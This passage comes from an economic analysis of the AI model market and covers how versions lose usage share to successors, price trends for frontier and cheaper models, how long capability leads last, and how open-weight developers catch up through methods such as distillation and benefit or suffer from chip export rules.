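A model could also lose share without any application dropping it, if the applications that use it are less successful than others. For example, two coding tools might start out equal in size, one running on an old model and the other on a new one. If the second tool becomes nine times as large as the first, the old model's share falls from 50 to 10 percent, even though neither tool has changed its model.

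Zhang and colleagues tested this with their records of 277 applications. They split each weekly change in a version's share into changes in how much each application used the version and changes in the size of the applications. For 77 frontier versions in their first half-year, the first part accounted for 116 percent of the decline and the second for minus 16 percent. The decline came entirely from applications giving a larger share of their work to other models. It was slightly offset because the applications that relied on older versions grew a little faster than the rest.

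The result doesn't depend on small or short-lived applications. Among the largest quarter, changes within applications accounted for 133 percent of the decline. A new frontier version typically enters an application's ten most-used models one week after it goes on sale, and its share there peaks about three weeks later.

These records also allow a direct test of whether successors take more than their proportional share. Within an application, a new version took more from its developer's older versions than from other companies' versions, but the difference was too imprecisely estimated to distinguish from zero. Existing versions close to the new one in capability lost no more than versions further away. These results give some support to the plain logit model but are far from ruling out the nested one.

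The application records are strong evidence against the idea that old models decline only because their customers do, but they don't show why an application changes its model. A developer might switch because the new model does better work in tests, because it costs less, or because the application's users ask for the latest name.

### Why single releases are hard to measure

Comparing a version's share before and after a rival's launch can't show that rivals cause the decline, because launches are too frequent. An existing version's share falls by about 23 percent on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by about 21 percent in the few four-week periods without one.

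Taken alone, those figures suggest that a rival's launch hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues point out that periods without a rival release are rare, with 310 cases against more than 9,000 with one, and that most involve versions far from the frontier. Customers are also still moving to models that came out earlier. These are good reasons to distrust the comparison, but the comparison still doesn't support the theory.

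A more detailed test was no more helpful. If the logit model is right, newcomers that take a larger share should hurt existing versions more. Over eight-week periods, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between the harm to existing versions and either the newcomer's share or its capability. Each period contained about three comparable releases on average, so the effect of any one may have been hard to separate from the others'. The case that rivals cause the decline therefore depends on the anchor calculation and the accuracy of the decay rule.

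The decay rule also has a weakness, because capability isn't randomly assigned to models. The most capable versions may also be the most reliable, have the best tools or get the most publicity, and θ would then include the effects of those advantages. Allowing for anything that affects a whole developer in a given quarter, such as its reputation, changes θ by only 5 percent. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on different tests, changes it by about 11 percent. Measuring capability only by tests of multi-step tasks lowers θ by 30 percent, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to having fewer tests. None of these checks removes the effect of advantages that benchmarks miss and that one version has over another from the same developer.

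Demirer and colleagues describe the ideal experiment, which would give a new model to randomly chosen users and not to others, but they did not have one. A provider could run it while rolling out a new version gradually, and so measure directly how many customers leave an old model because a better one exists. For now, the best outside support for the rule is that it predicts reasonably well, on average, how quickly versions decline in twelve kinds of work. A later section describes that test.

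### When a provider stops releasing

The rule can also be applied to a whole company. Zhang and colleagues consider a market in which three closed-model providers each have 27 percent, and free and other models have the remaining 19 percent. If one of the three stops releasing models and the others keep improving, *s* is 0.27 and the rule gives a decline of 2.07 log points a year. The decline speeds up as the company shrinks, because improving rivals make up more of the market. The company's share would fall from 27 percent to about 2 percent in a year.

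Even a delay can reduce a provider's share. In the same market, a provider that falls 0.3 units of capability behind, about three and a half months of frontier progress, eventually drops from a 27 percent share to 14 percent. One that gets 0.3 units ahead rises to 46 percent. These figures assume that prices stay the same and that customers are free to leave, as most are on OpenRouter. A provider with nothing new to sell could slow its decline by cutting prices, but this would reduce its margin. Customers on long contracts would also take longer to leave.

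For the same reason, providers would usually be wrong to hold back a new version to protect an old one. The table of gains and losses shows who took the share, but not who would have taken it without a particular release. If Anthropic had not launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have kept its customers longer, but rivals would have continued to improve, and many of those customers would eventually have left Anthropic altogether.

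Anthropic's individual model versions on OpenRouter gained and then lost customers like everyone else's, but the company still had the largest weekly revenue of any developer in 106 of the 116 weeks up to May 2026. It released 8 of the 30 frontier versions in that period, and the median one came out a week after a rival's frontier release.

If all the closed-model providers stopped improving their models at the same time, the competitive pressure on each would fall by about three quarters. Open-weight models would keep improving, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that each closed provider would still lose about 41 percent of its share each year (0.53 log points). This assumes that open-weight developers could keep up their pace without an advancing frontier to follow. If they depend on the leaders for ideas or training examples, the decline would be slower.

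## Do prices fall for the best models as they do for the rest?

GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when OpenAI released it in March 2023. It still cost $30 more than a year later, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, an article about the 2024 price cuts. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that by February 2025 Google was selling Gemini 2.0 Flash, which beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks, for $0.10. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 that same month at $75.

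Over those two years, the price of GPT-4-level capability fell 300-fold, while the price of OpenAI's newest top model more than doubled. The list price of a single version barely changed. Most statistics about falling AI prices measure the price of a fixed level of capability, but a provider that hopes to profit from its lead depends on the price of the best model.

### How fast a fixed level of capability gets cheaper

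Zhang and colleagues also used their OpenRouter data to build several price indexes, one of which holds quality constant. Statisticians do the same for computers. If a new laptop costs as much as last year's but runs twice as fast, they count that as a price cut. The researchers estimated how a version's list price varies with its capability, its speed, how much text it can take in at once, whether it reasons at length before answering, and whether its weights are open. Any price change that remains after allowing for these differences is a change in the quality-adjusted price, which falls by 71 percent a year, or by half in just under seven months.

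| Price index | Change per year |
|---|---|
| List price for constant quality | −71% |
| List prices of versions already on sale, each counted equally | −14% |
| List prices of versions already on sale, weighted by use | about +11% |
| Average price that customers pay per token | −17% |

The prices of existing versions rise in an index that gives more weight to the popular ones. This is mostly because Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash started at promotional prices and became more expensive once customers had adopted them. Providers rarely raise or lower the price of an existing version.

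Capability therefore gets cheaper almost entirely through new models. Customers move to those models, but the average price they pay per token falls by only 17 percent a year. They have taken most of the gain as better models rather than cheaper tokens.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found much larger falls. It measured how quickly the price of reaching a given score on each of six benchmarks fell between April 2023 and March 2025. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. By comparison, a fall of 71 percent is only about 3.4-fold.

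Differences in method explain much of the gap. Epoch AI measures what a customer must pay to reach a certain score, so one cheap new model is enough to lower the price, even if few people use it. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to the models that customers use most. The first model to reach a high score is also usually expensive, which makes the later fall look steep. And a small model can do well on one benchmark without matching the older model at everything else. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were the most recent and might not last.

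Estimates of the whole cost of getting an answer also vary. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of passing a mathematics test fell 24.5-fold a year for MATH 500 but only 3.2-fold a year for AIME 2024. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that costs fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). Even at the slowest of these rates, the price of a given capability falls below a third of its starting level within a year.

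### Why Du's price tiers can't settle the question

Du tried to measure whether the best models follow the same trend. Du collected 62 prices of well-known models from June 2020 to March 2026 and sorted them into three tiers by price per million input tokens. Economy models cost less than $0.50, mid-tier models $0.50 to $5, and flagships more than $5. Du then fitted a steady percentage decline to each tier, using 60 of the 62 records.

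| Tier | Records | Time for the price to halve | Variation in price that the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 23 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid | 25 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | 12 | 3.59 years | 3% |

The first two rates are slower than the 71 percent a year on OpenRouter because Du doesn't hold capability constant. A cheap model in 2026 can do far more than a cheap model could in 2023. A steady decline fits flagship prices so poorly that Du concludes they don't follow one. Du attributes this to the temporary premium providers can charge for a new ability. In three of the four quarters Du examined, reasoning models cost 19 to 83 times as much as other models. The exception was early 2025, when DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model.

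But defining the tiers by price can hide a fall, because any model that gets cheap enough leaves the top tier and drops out of its average. For example, two lines of top models might both halve in price every year, one going from $40 to $20 to $10 and the other from $16 to $8 to $4. In the third year the second line drops below $5, so it no longer counts as a flagship. The average flagship price goes from $28 to $14 to $10, and the last step looks like a fall of 29 percent even though both prices fell by half.

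Du also didn't apply the limits consistently. The mid-tier series starts in June 2020, when the only candidate was GPT-3 at $60, and Du's typical example of a mid-tier decline begins with GPT-4 at $30. Both prices are far above the tier's $5 ceiling. Moving these early models to the flagship tier would make that tier's starting price much higher and its decline probably clearer. But the sample has no price above $60, so it omits GPT-4.5 at $75, and including that model would make the decline less clear.

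Twelve prices over less than two years are too few to tell a flat trend from a falling one. Du reports that the estimated flagship trend was downward in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data, which is hard to reconcile with a trend that explains 3 percent of the variation. The study gives reasonable evidence that cheap models keep getting cheaper, but it leaves open whether the best models do too.

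### What the best models cost at launch

A list of launch prices avoids the problem, since it includes models because they are a company's best, whatever they cost. The table lists OpenAI's leading models and, from June 2026, Anthropic's Fable models. The prices up to o3 come from Du, those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 from the price tracker UsagePricing, and that of GPT-5.2 from the news site TestingCatalog. The prices of the most recent models come from the providers' own pages, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

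| Release | Model | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | $60 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 |
| December 2024 | o1 | $15 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $75 |
| Spring 2025 | o3 | $10 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 | $2.50 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 |
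| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 |

Until May 2024, the best models got cheaper along with other models. Since then, their prices have gone up and down with no clear trend. In the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the input price rose eightfold and the output price rose fivefold, from $10 to $50. By the estimates above, the price of a fixed level of capability would have fallen by 70 percent or more in that time.

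Part of the increase comes from OpenAI adding a more expensive model, Astra, above its standard one. GPT-6.2 Sol, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as a model for everyday work, costs $2 for input and $10 for output, close to what GPT-5 cost. Anthropic did something similar in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 4.8, as the cost-management company Finout pointed out. Customers therefore pay about as much per token for a good current model as they did in 2025, but several times more for the best one available.

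Gundlach and colleagues similarly warn that much of the progress on benchmarks has come from using more expensive models. The table is also limited evidence about profit, because a larger model usually costs more to run. A provider can charge $10 where it used to charge $1.25 without keeping a larger share of each dollar.

Anthropic's most capable models got cheaper during 2026. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations since April. Fable 5.2 then cost 20 percent less than Fable 5. However, this decline covers only seven months and began from an unusually expensive model with few customers.

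### How providers lose and regain pricing power

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were charging the same for their best general models, $10 for input and $50 for output. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. OpenAI followed eight days later with GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, as Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. Both companies had improved their models while cutting the price.

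Competition is the most likely reason for the 20 percent price cut. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that OpenAI's coding product, Codex, had been gaining on Anthropic's Claude Code because it was cheaper. Competition between frontier providers can therefore push down prices even for the best models. Still, the cut is small compared with the price drops for some less capable models.

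OpenAI launched its reasoning model o3 in spring 2025 at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80 percent in June, to $2 and $8. This matched the price of GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, so OpenAI no longer charged extra per token for reasoning. DeepSeek had been selling its reasoning model R1 for $0.55 per million input tokens since January. The cut is consistent with rivals having weakened OpenAI's pricing power, but OpenAI may also have found a cheaper way to run o3.

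OpenAI left o1's price unchanged. A later price table from ScriptByAI, a site that covers AI tools, still lists o1 at $15 and $60, seven and a half times the price of its successor. Few customers would choose it at that price. OpenAI cut the price of its current reasoning model to keep it competitive and let the old one lose customers, as providers usually do.

OpenAI repeatedly cut prices for its cheaper models in 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna launched in July at $1 for input and $6 for output. By September it cost $0.20 and $1.20, according to eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing*. On 22 September OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026). GPT-6 Astra cost a hundred times as much as the new Luna in late September, whereas GPT-5.5 had cost five times as much as the earlier Luna in July.

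Such cuts needn't reduce revenue. After an 80 percent cut, a provider earns as much as before if usage grows fivefold. During the July and August 2026 discount described earlier, Luna's daily use on OpenRouter rose to 13.8 times its previous level, so revenue from it would have fallen only if the discount had been deeper than about 93 percent. Profit may still have fallen, because OpenAI had to serve nearly fourteen times as many requests.

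The Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 at $3 for input and $15 for output, the same prices as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Chinese developers had previously competed mainly on low prices. DeepSeek's V2, for example, cost $0.14 when it came out in May 2024. Moonshot evidently believed that Kimi K3 was good enough for customers to pay the price of an established American model. Sales data would be needed to tell whether they did, since a company can set any list price it likes.

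Anthropic was already charging the Sonnet price that Moonshot matched, $3 and $15, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It has kept that price for its mid-range models while making them much more capable, which is another way for customers to get more for their money without any list price falling.

### Price per token and cost per task

Customers pay for tokens, but they want finished work. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses, including those used in failed attempts. A model with a higher price per token can therefore cost less per task if it uses fewer tokens.

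The cost of a given result can fall even when the price per token rises, as one comparison in gu-log's summary of Epoch AI's research shows. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, set to high effort, solved about 27 percent of a set of university-level mathematics problems and generated 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2, set to low effort, got the same score with 5 million. Output tokens cost $4.40 per million on o4-mini and $14 on GPT-5.2, more than three times as much. Leaving aside the small cost of sending the questions, the total still fell from about $189 to $70, or by 63 percent.

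At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task, according to the cost-management company CloudZero. OpenAI had just doubled its top price, so it had an interest in making this argument, but its later figures support it. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The lower token price alone would have cut the cost by 20 percent. Most of the rest of the saving must come from using fewer tokens, or more of the discounted kind described below.

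OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on this test at 5 percent of the cost, although the two models have the same list price. OpenAI chose the test, and Fable's results left out nine tasks on which a weaker model had replaced it, so the twentyfold difference in cost may not hold for other work. But even a much smaller difference would matter more to a customer than November's 20 percent price cuts.

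The cost of using the same model can also vary widely with how much effort the customer asks for. Willison tests new models by having them draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and he recorded the cost of each drawing.

| Effort setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37¢ | 11.55¢ |
| Extra high | 33.85¢ | 17.70¢ |
| Maximum | 63.21¢ | 88.71¢ |

At the two lower settings, the cost of a drawing fell by more than the new model's 20 percent price cut. At the maximum setting it rose 40 percent, so the new model must have used roughly 75 percent more tokens. Each figure comes from a single drawing, and a second attempt might cost more or less. Still, moving from extra high to maximum effort multiplied the cost by five at the same list price.

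Agents carry out long tasks in many steps, and at each step the software resends the whole history of the task to the model. Providers store text that the model has already processed and charge less for reusing it, a practice called caching. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and sends 100,000 tokens of stored history each time, or 5 million tokens in all. This costs $5 on GPT-6 Astra, at $1 per million cached tokens, compared with $2 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $1 on Fable 5.2.

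Some of the largest price cuts at the frontier have been of this kind, and a table of launch prices doesn't show them. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept the main prices at $10 and $50 but cut the price of reusing processed text by 75 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The best models became considerably cheaper in the autumn of 2026 for customers who run long tasks, but at most 20 percent cheaper for those who send short, unrelated questions.

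### Why bills rise while tokens get cheaper

Customers respond to cheaper and better models by using far more of them. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000 times as many. The average price per token fell by 17 percent a year, or about 40 percent over the same period. Much of the growth in usage came from new customers, so it doesn't measure how any one company's bill changed, but an existing customer's bill can grow quickly too.

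In 2025, a hypothetical company uses GPT-5 to answer 10,000 questions a month, with 1,000 output tokens per answer. At $10 per million output tokens, it pays $100 a month. A year later, it gives GPT-6.2 Sol 1,000 longer jobs a month, such as fixing faults in its software, which take 200,000 output tokens each. The price is still $10 per million, but the company now uses 200 million tokens a month and pays $2,000. With GPT-6.2 Astra, at $40 per million, the same jobs would cost $8,000 if they took as many tokens.

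The company may be happy to pay, because fixing a fault is worth more to it than answering a question. The higher bill doesn't mean the old work became more expensive, since the company could still get its 10,000 answers from GPT-6 Luna for $5.

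## How long does a capability lead last?

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That was five points above the previous record, according to Epoch AI's newsletter two days later. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equal roughly four months of progress. Anthropic kept this lead for only eight days, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

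GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after Fable 5.2. Training a frontier model takes longer than that, so OpenAI must have nearly finished Astra by the time Fable 5.2 was released, and the two companies were closer than their public scores suggested. Among the top providers, how long a lead lasts depends partly on when each company releases its models. Open-weight developers usually need months to match closed models, and until they do, customers who want that level of capability have to buy it from a closed provider.

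### First place among the leading providers

Epoch AI's scores show which company had the highest-scoring model on any date since GPT-4 came out.

| First place from | Company | Model that took it | Days before another company took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
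| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 200 |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 216 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | about three months |

First place changed hands nine times in the 39 months up to June 2026, but OpenAI held it on 86 percent of the days. Individual models led for much less time, with a record standing for 53 days on average from September 2024 to June 2026. In seven of twelve cases, OpenAI broke its own record.

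Some of these changes are within the margin of error. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but either score could be off by several points. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new test results come in. In its May 2026 data, Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, which would have given Google two more weeks in first place that February. In the later data used for the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro was behind GPT-5.3 Codex.

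The company that topped the index was usually not the one earning the most on OpenRouter. Anthropic earned the most there in nearly all of the 116 weeks up to May 2026, but it topped the index in only about 18. One possible reason is that an overall score hides differences between kinds of work. When GPT-6 Astra took the record in September 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and in mathematics but three points behind in software engineering. Programming makes up about half of the traffic OpenRouter classifies, so Anthropic may have been ahead in the work these customers paid for.

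The November 2026 rankings disagree in the same way. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) still ranked Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second, although Astra led in scientific research workflows and building 3D scenes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but called it bad at software engineering.

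Zhang and colleagues offer a theory of why companies keep overtaking each other. In their model, two equal companies decide each month whether to pay for a new release or keep selling the old version. A company with less than half of the market wins more customers by moving ahead than it loses by falling equally far behind, so matching the rival step by step is never its best choice. Instead, it waits and then overtakes the rival, and the two never release in the same month.

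In the model, how often the lead changes depends on what a release costs. If a release costs 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the market's annual revenue, each company releases four to six times a year and the lead changes eight to twelve times. At 4 to 6 percent, each releases once or twice a year and the lead changes two or three times. The real leaders release about as often as companies in the low-cost case, but the lead has changed about as often as in the high-cost case. The model explains why leads alternate but doesn't predict the pace well, perhaps because real companies are not equal.

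### Why a provider's lead outlasts its versions

A company can lose first place to one rival and still be well ahead of the others. Zhang and colleagues measured this wider lead for 22 developers between March 2024 and October 2026 by comparing each developer's best model with the average of the five leading developers. They found 47 jumps, or months in which a developer's own release improved its position by at least 0.15 units of capability (the best available model gains about one unit a year).

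On average, a developer gained 0.51 units in the month of the jump and retained 0.33 units after six months and 0.20 after a year. A line fitted through the months after the peak gives a decline of 0.74 log points a year, and other ways of defining a jump give 0.47 and 0.67. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, so the lead halves in 12 to 17 months. By comparison, a single frontier version loses revenue share at 3.2 log points a year.

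Both rates can hold because a released model's capability stays fixed while its provider keeps releasing better models. Suppose a provider releases a model 0.51 units better than the average of its rivals. By the demand estimates described earlier, the model has about four times the appeal of an average rival at the same price. A year later the rivals have gained one unit, so the same model is half a unit behind and has about a quarter of their appeal. But the provider has released newer models, and if its lead has shrunk to 0.20 units, its best model still has 1.7 times the appeal of the average rival. Over the year, the old model's relative appeal has fallen by 94 percent, while that of the provider's best model has fallen by 57 percent.

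The slow rate is also compatible with an eight-day lead because it is based on a provider's average distance from its rivals. If a provider is half a unit ahead of each of five rivals and one of them draws level, the average distance falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. The provider now shares first place but keeps four fifths of its lead by this measure.

The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.42 log points a year for the main version and a range that includes zero for the strictest definition of a jump. The 47 jumps also include developers that moved from far behind to slightly behind, so the estimate describes how long developers in general keep their gains, and only partly how long a leader stays ahead. Developers' revenue gains from a jump showed no measurable decline within a year, but the margin of error is wide. Companies at the top often trade places but rarely drop far,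 and a developer's distance from the leaders is a good guide to its distance six months later.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A follower's distance from the leader has two measures, the capability lag in months and the score gap, which is the difference between their best models' scores on the same day.

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data of that May. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. The best closed model on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, so the score gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and widened the gap to 7.8 points, while the lag was still five months. The lag would then grow by a day each day until someone released a better open-weight model.

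Epoch AI made this comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On average, the best open-weight model was four months and 8 points behind. Mozilla's September report cites both figures, but they seem inconsistent, because at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart.

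Most of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. Every score has a margin of error because it depends on which benchmarks are available. To account for this, Epoch AI drew many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated all the scores each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beat an earlier closed record holder in at least 5 percent of the samples. A model can pass this test even if it is probably still worse than the closed model. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

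An open-weight model thus stops being clearly worse after four months and scores higher after six. The remaining difference between six and seven months is small enough to ignore, because the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 11 points, and gaining 7 points at the average pace takes exactly six months.

Mozilla also made its own estimate of the lag, using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs for it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. The length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and a factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind (0.8 × 5.5). For Claude Opus 4.6 the length was about 12 hours, which would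 put a comparable open-weight model at about seven hours.

In Mozilla's fit, the open-weight models also improve faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about eleven months. I would need more evidence to forecast this, because Mozilla calls its calculation simplified and Epoch AI's figures show the lag growing slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026.

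Estimates of a capability lead depend as much on the choice of benchmarks as on the choice of method. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that it matched GPT-5.4, which was then 3.4 months old, on Artificial Analysis's index. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 scored well below GPT-5.4, and closed models had passed its score almost seven months earlier.

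It is also unclear whether the gap is narrowing. Zhang and colleagues find that it halved between February 2024 and May 2026, from 0.76 to 0.39 units, or from about nine months of frontier progress to four and a half. On Epoch AI's scale, however, it was about 8 points in February 2024 and between 8 and 11 in May 2026, depending on the edition of the data. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if all closed providers stopped improving, a narrowing of the size they measured would raise the share each loses in a year from 41 to 66 percent.

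### How followers catch up

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 that December. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025 and reported that it matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Results on Epoch AI's broader index are more mixed.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 |
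| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 |

R1 passed o1-preview after four months. No open-weight model scored higher than the full o1 until July 2025, seven months after o1's release, though the May update of R1 scored too close to o1 to tell which was better.

OpenAI had announced that it trained o1 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but it kept the details secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from customers. Just knowing that the approach worked was a great help to competitors. DeepSeek took its existing model V3, had it attempt mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and trained it to produce more attempts like those that succeeded. It then published the method and the weights, so later developers didn't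 have to work out the method again.

Followers also need less computation to reach the same capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's V3 came 21 months after OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 7 points higher, and took less than a sixth of the computation to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months, with perhaps a tenth of the computation, although Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. These figures leave out the experiments behind the training runs. A follower probably saves even more on experiments, because it can skip ideas that others have shown to fail.

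Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was nearly seven months behind the frontier. Meta hired many people from OpenAI, Google and other rivals in mid-2025, and its Muse Spark model, released a year after Maverick, was less than five months behind. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to hiring alone.

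Distillation is the most direct way to copy a model. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model to give the same answers. DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares this method with reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek also used to train R1. One of Alibaba's smaller models solved 47 percent of the problems from a US school mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 73 percent when it was trained instead on answers written by R1.

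A leading model's answers are also cheap to buy as training data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. If each example had 5,000 tokens, a follower would need 4 billion tokens, which would cost $160,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million. The follower would still have to pay for a capable model to train and for the training itself.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Neither statement shows how much distillation contributed to R1, but it can't have been the whole method, since OpenAI never showed o1's raw reasoning to anyone outside the company.

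A follower that relies on distillation has to wait until the leader releases a model, then collect that model's answers and train on them. Distillation can shorten the follower's lag, but the follower needs something else to get ahead.

### What could make the lag longer

Providers can make distillation harder. They forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing ones, hide the raw reasoning and close accounts that send suspicious requests. Anthropic built a safeguard against distillation into Claude Fable 5 and doesn't publish how it works, because the details would help people get around it. The software engineer Addy Osmani accepts the secrecy but objects that honest customers can get more cautious treatment without being told. With stronger protection, paying customers may therefore get worse answers and not know why.

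A provider can also keep its best model to itself or share it with only a few partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This protects the provider's lead, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. But the provider also gives up much of the income from the model, because most customers can't buy it.

The US government is trying to slow Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models, by limiting their access to chips. It has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the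 time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

Having fewer chips could increase a developer's lag by slowing its releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, 4.4 months after closed models had passed its score. If Moonshot releases a major model every six months, and each is 4.4 months behind at release, the lag grows to 10.4 months before the next release and averages 7.4. With a year between releases, it grows to 16.4 months and averages 10.4. The true effect could be larger, because a company with fewer chips may also release models that are further behind from the start. It could be smaller for open-weight models as a group, because other developers release models in between.

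The record so far gives the restrictions modest support at best. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by between 4 and 14 months at different times, according to Epoch AI. All of that happened under export controls, and R1 did too. The new rule closes off one of the ways in which Chinese developers coped with those controls, so their past performance may be too optimistic a guide. By early December the rule was only about two weeks old, too recent to have affected any released model. (A later section considers whether leaders could extend their lead by using their own models for research.)

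### Do benchmarks understate the gap?

Epoch AI gives two reasons to think its estimate of the lag is too short. Closed providers sometimes hold back their most capable models, which then have no public score. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. A customer's own work resembles a private benchmark, since no developer has seen it in advance.

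When scores are compared directly, open-weight models are hardly further behind closed models in cybersecurity than they are in general. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, was where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The general lag is six months by direct comparison and four by a more lenient measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

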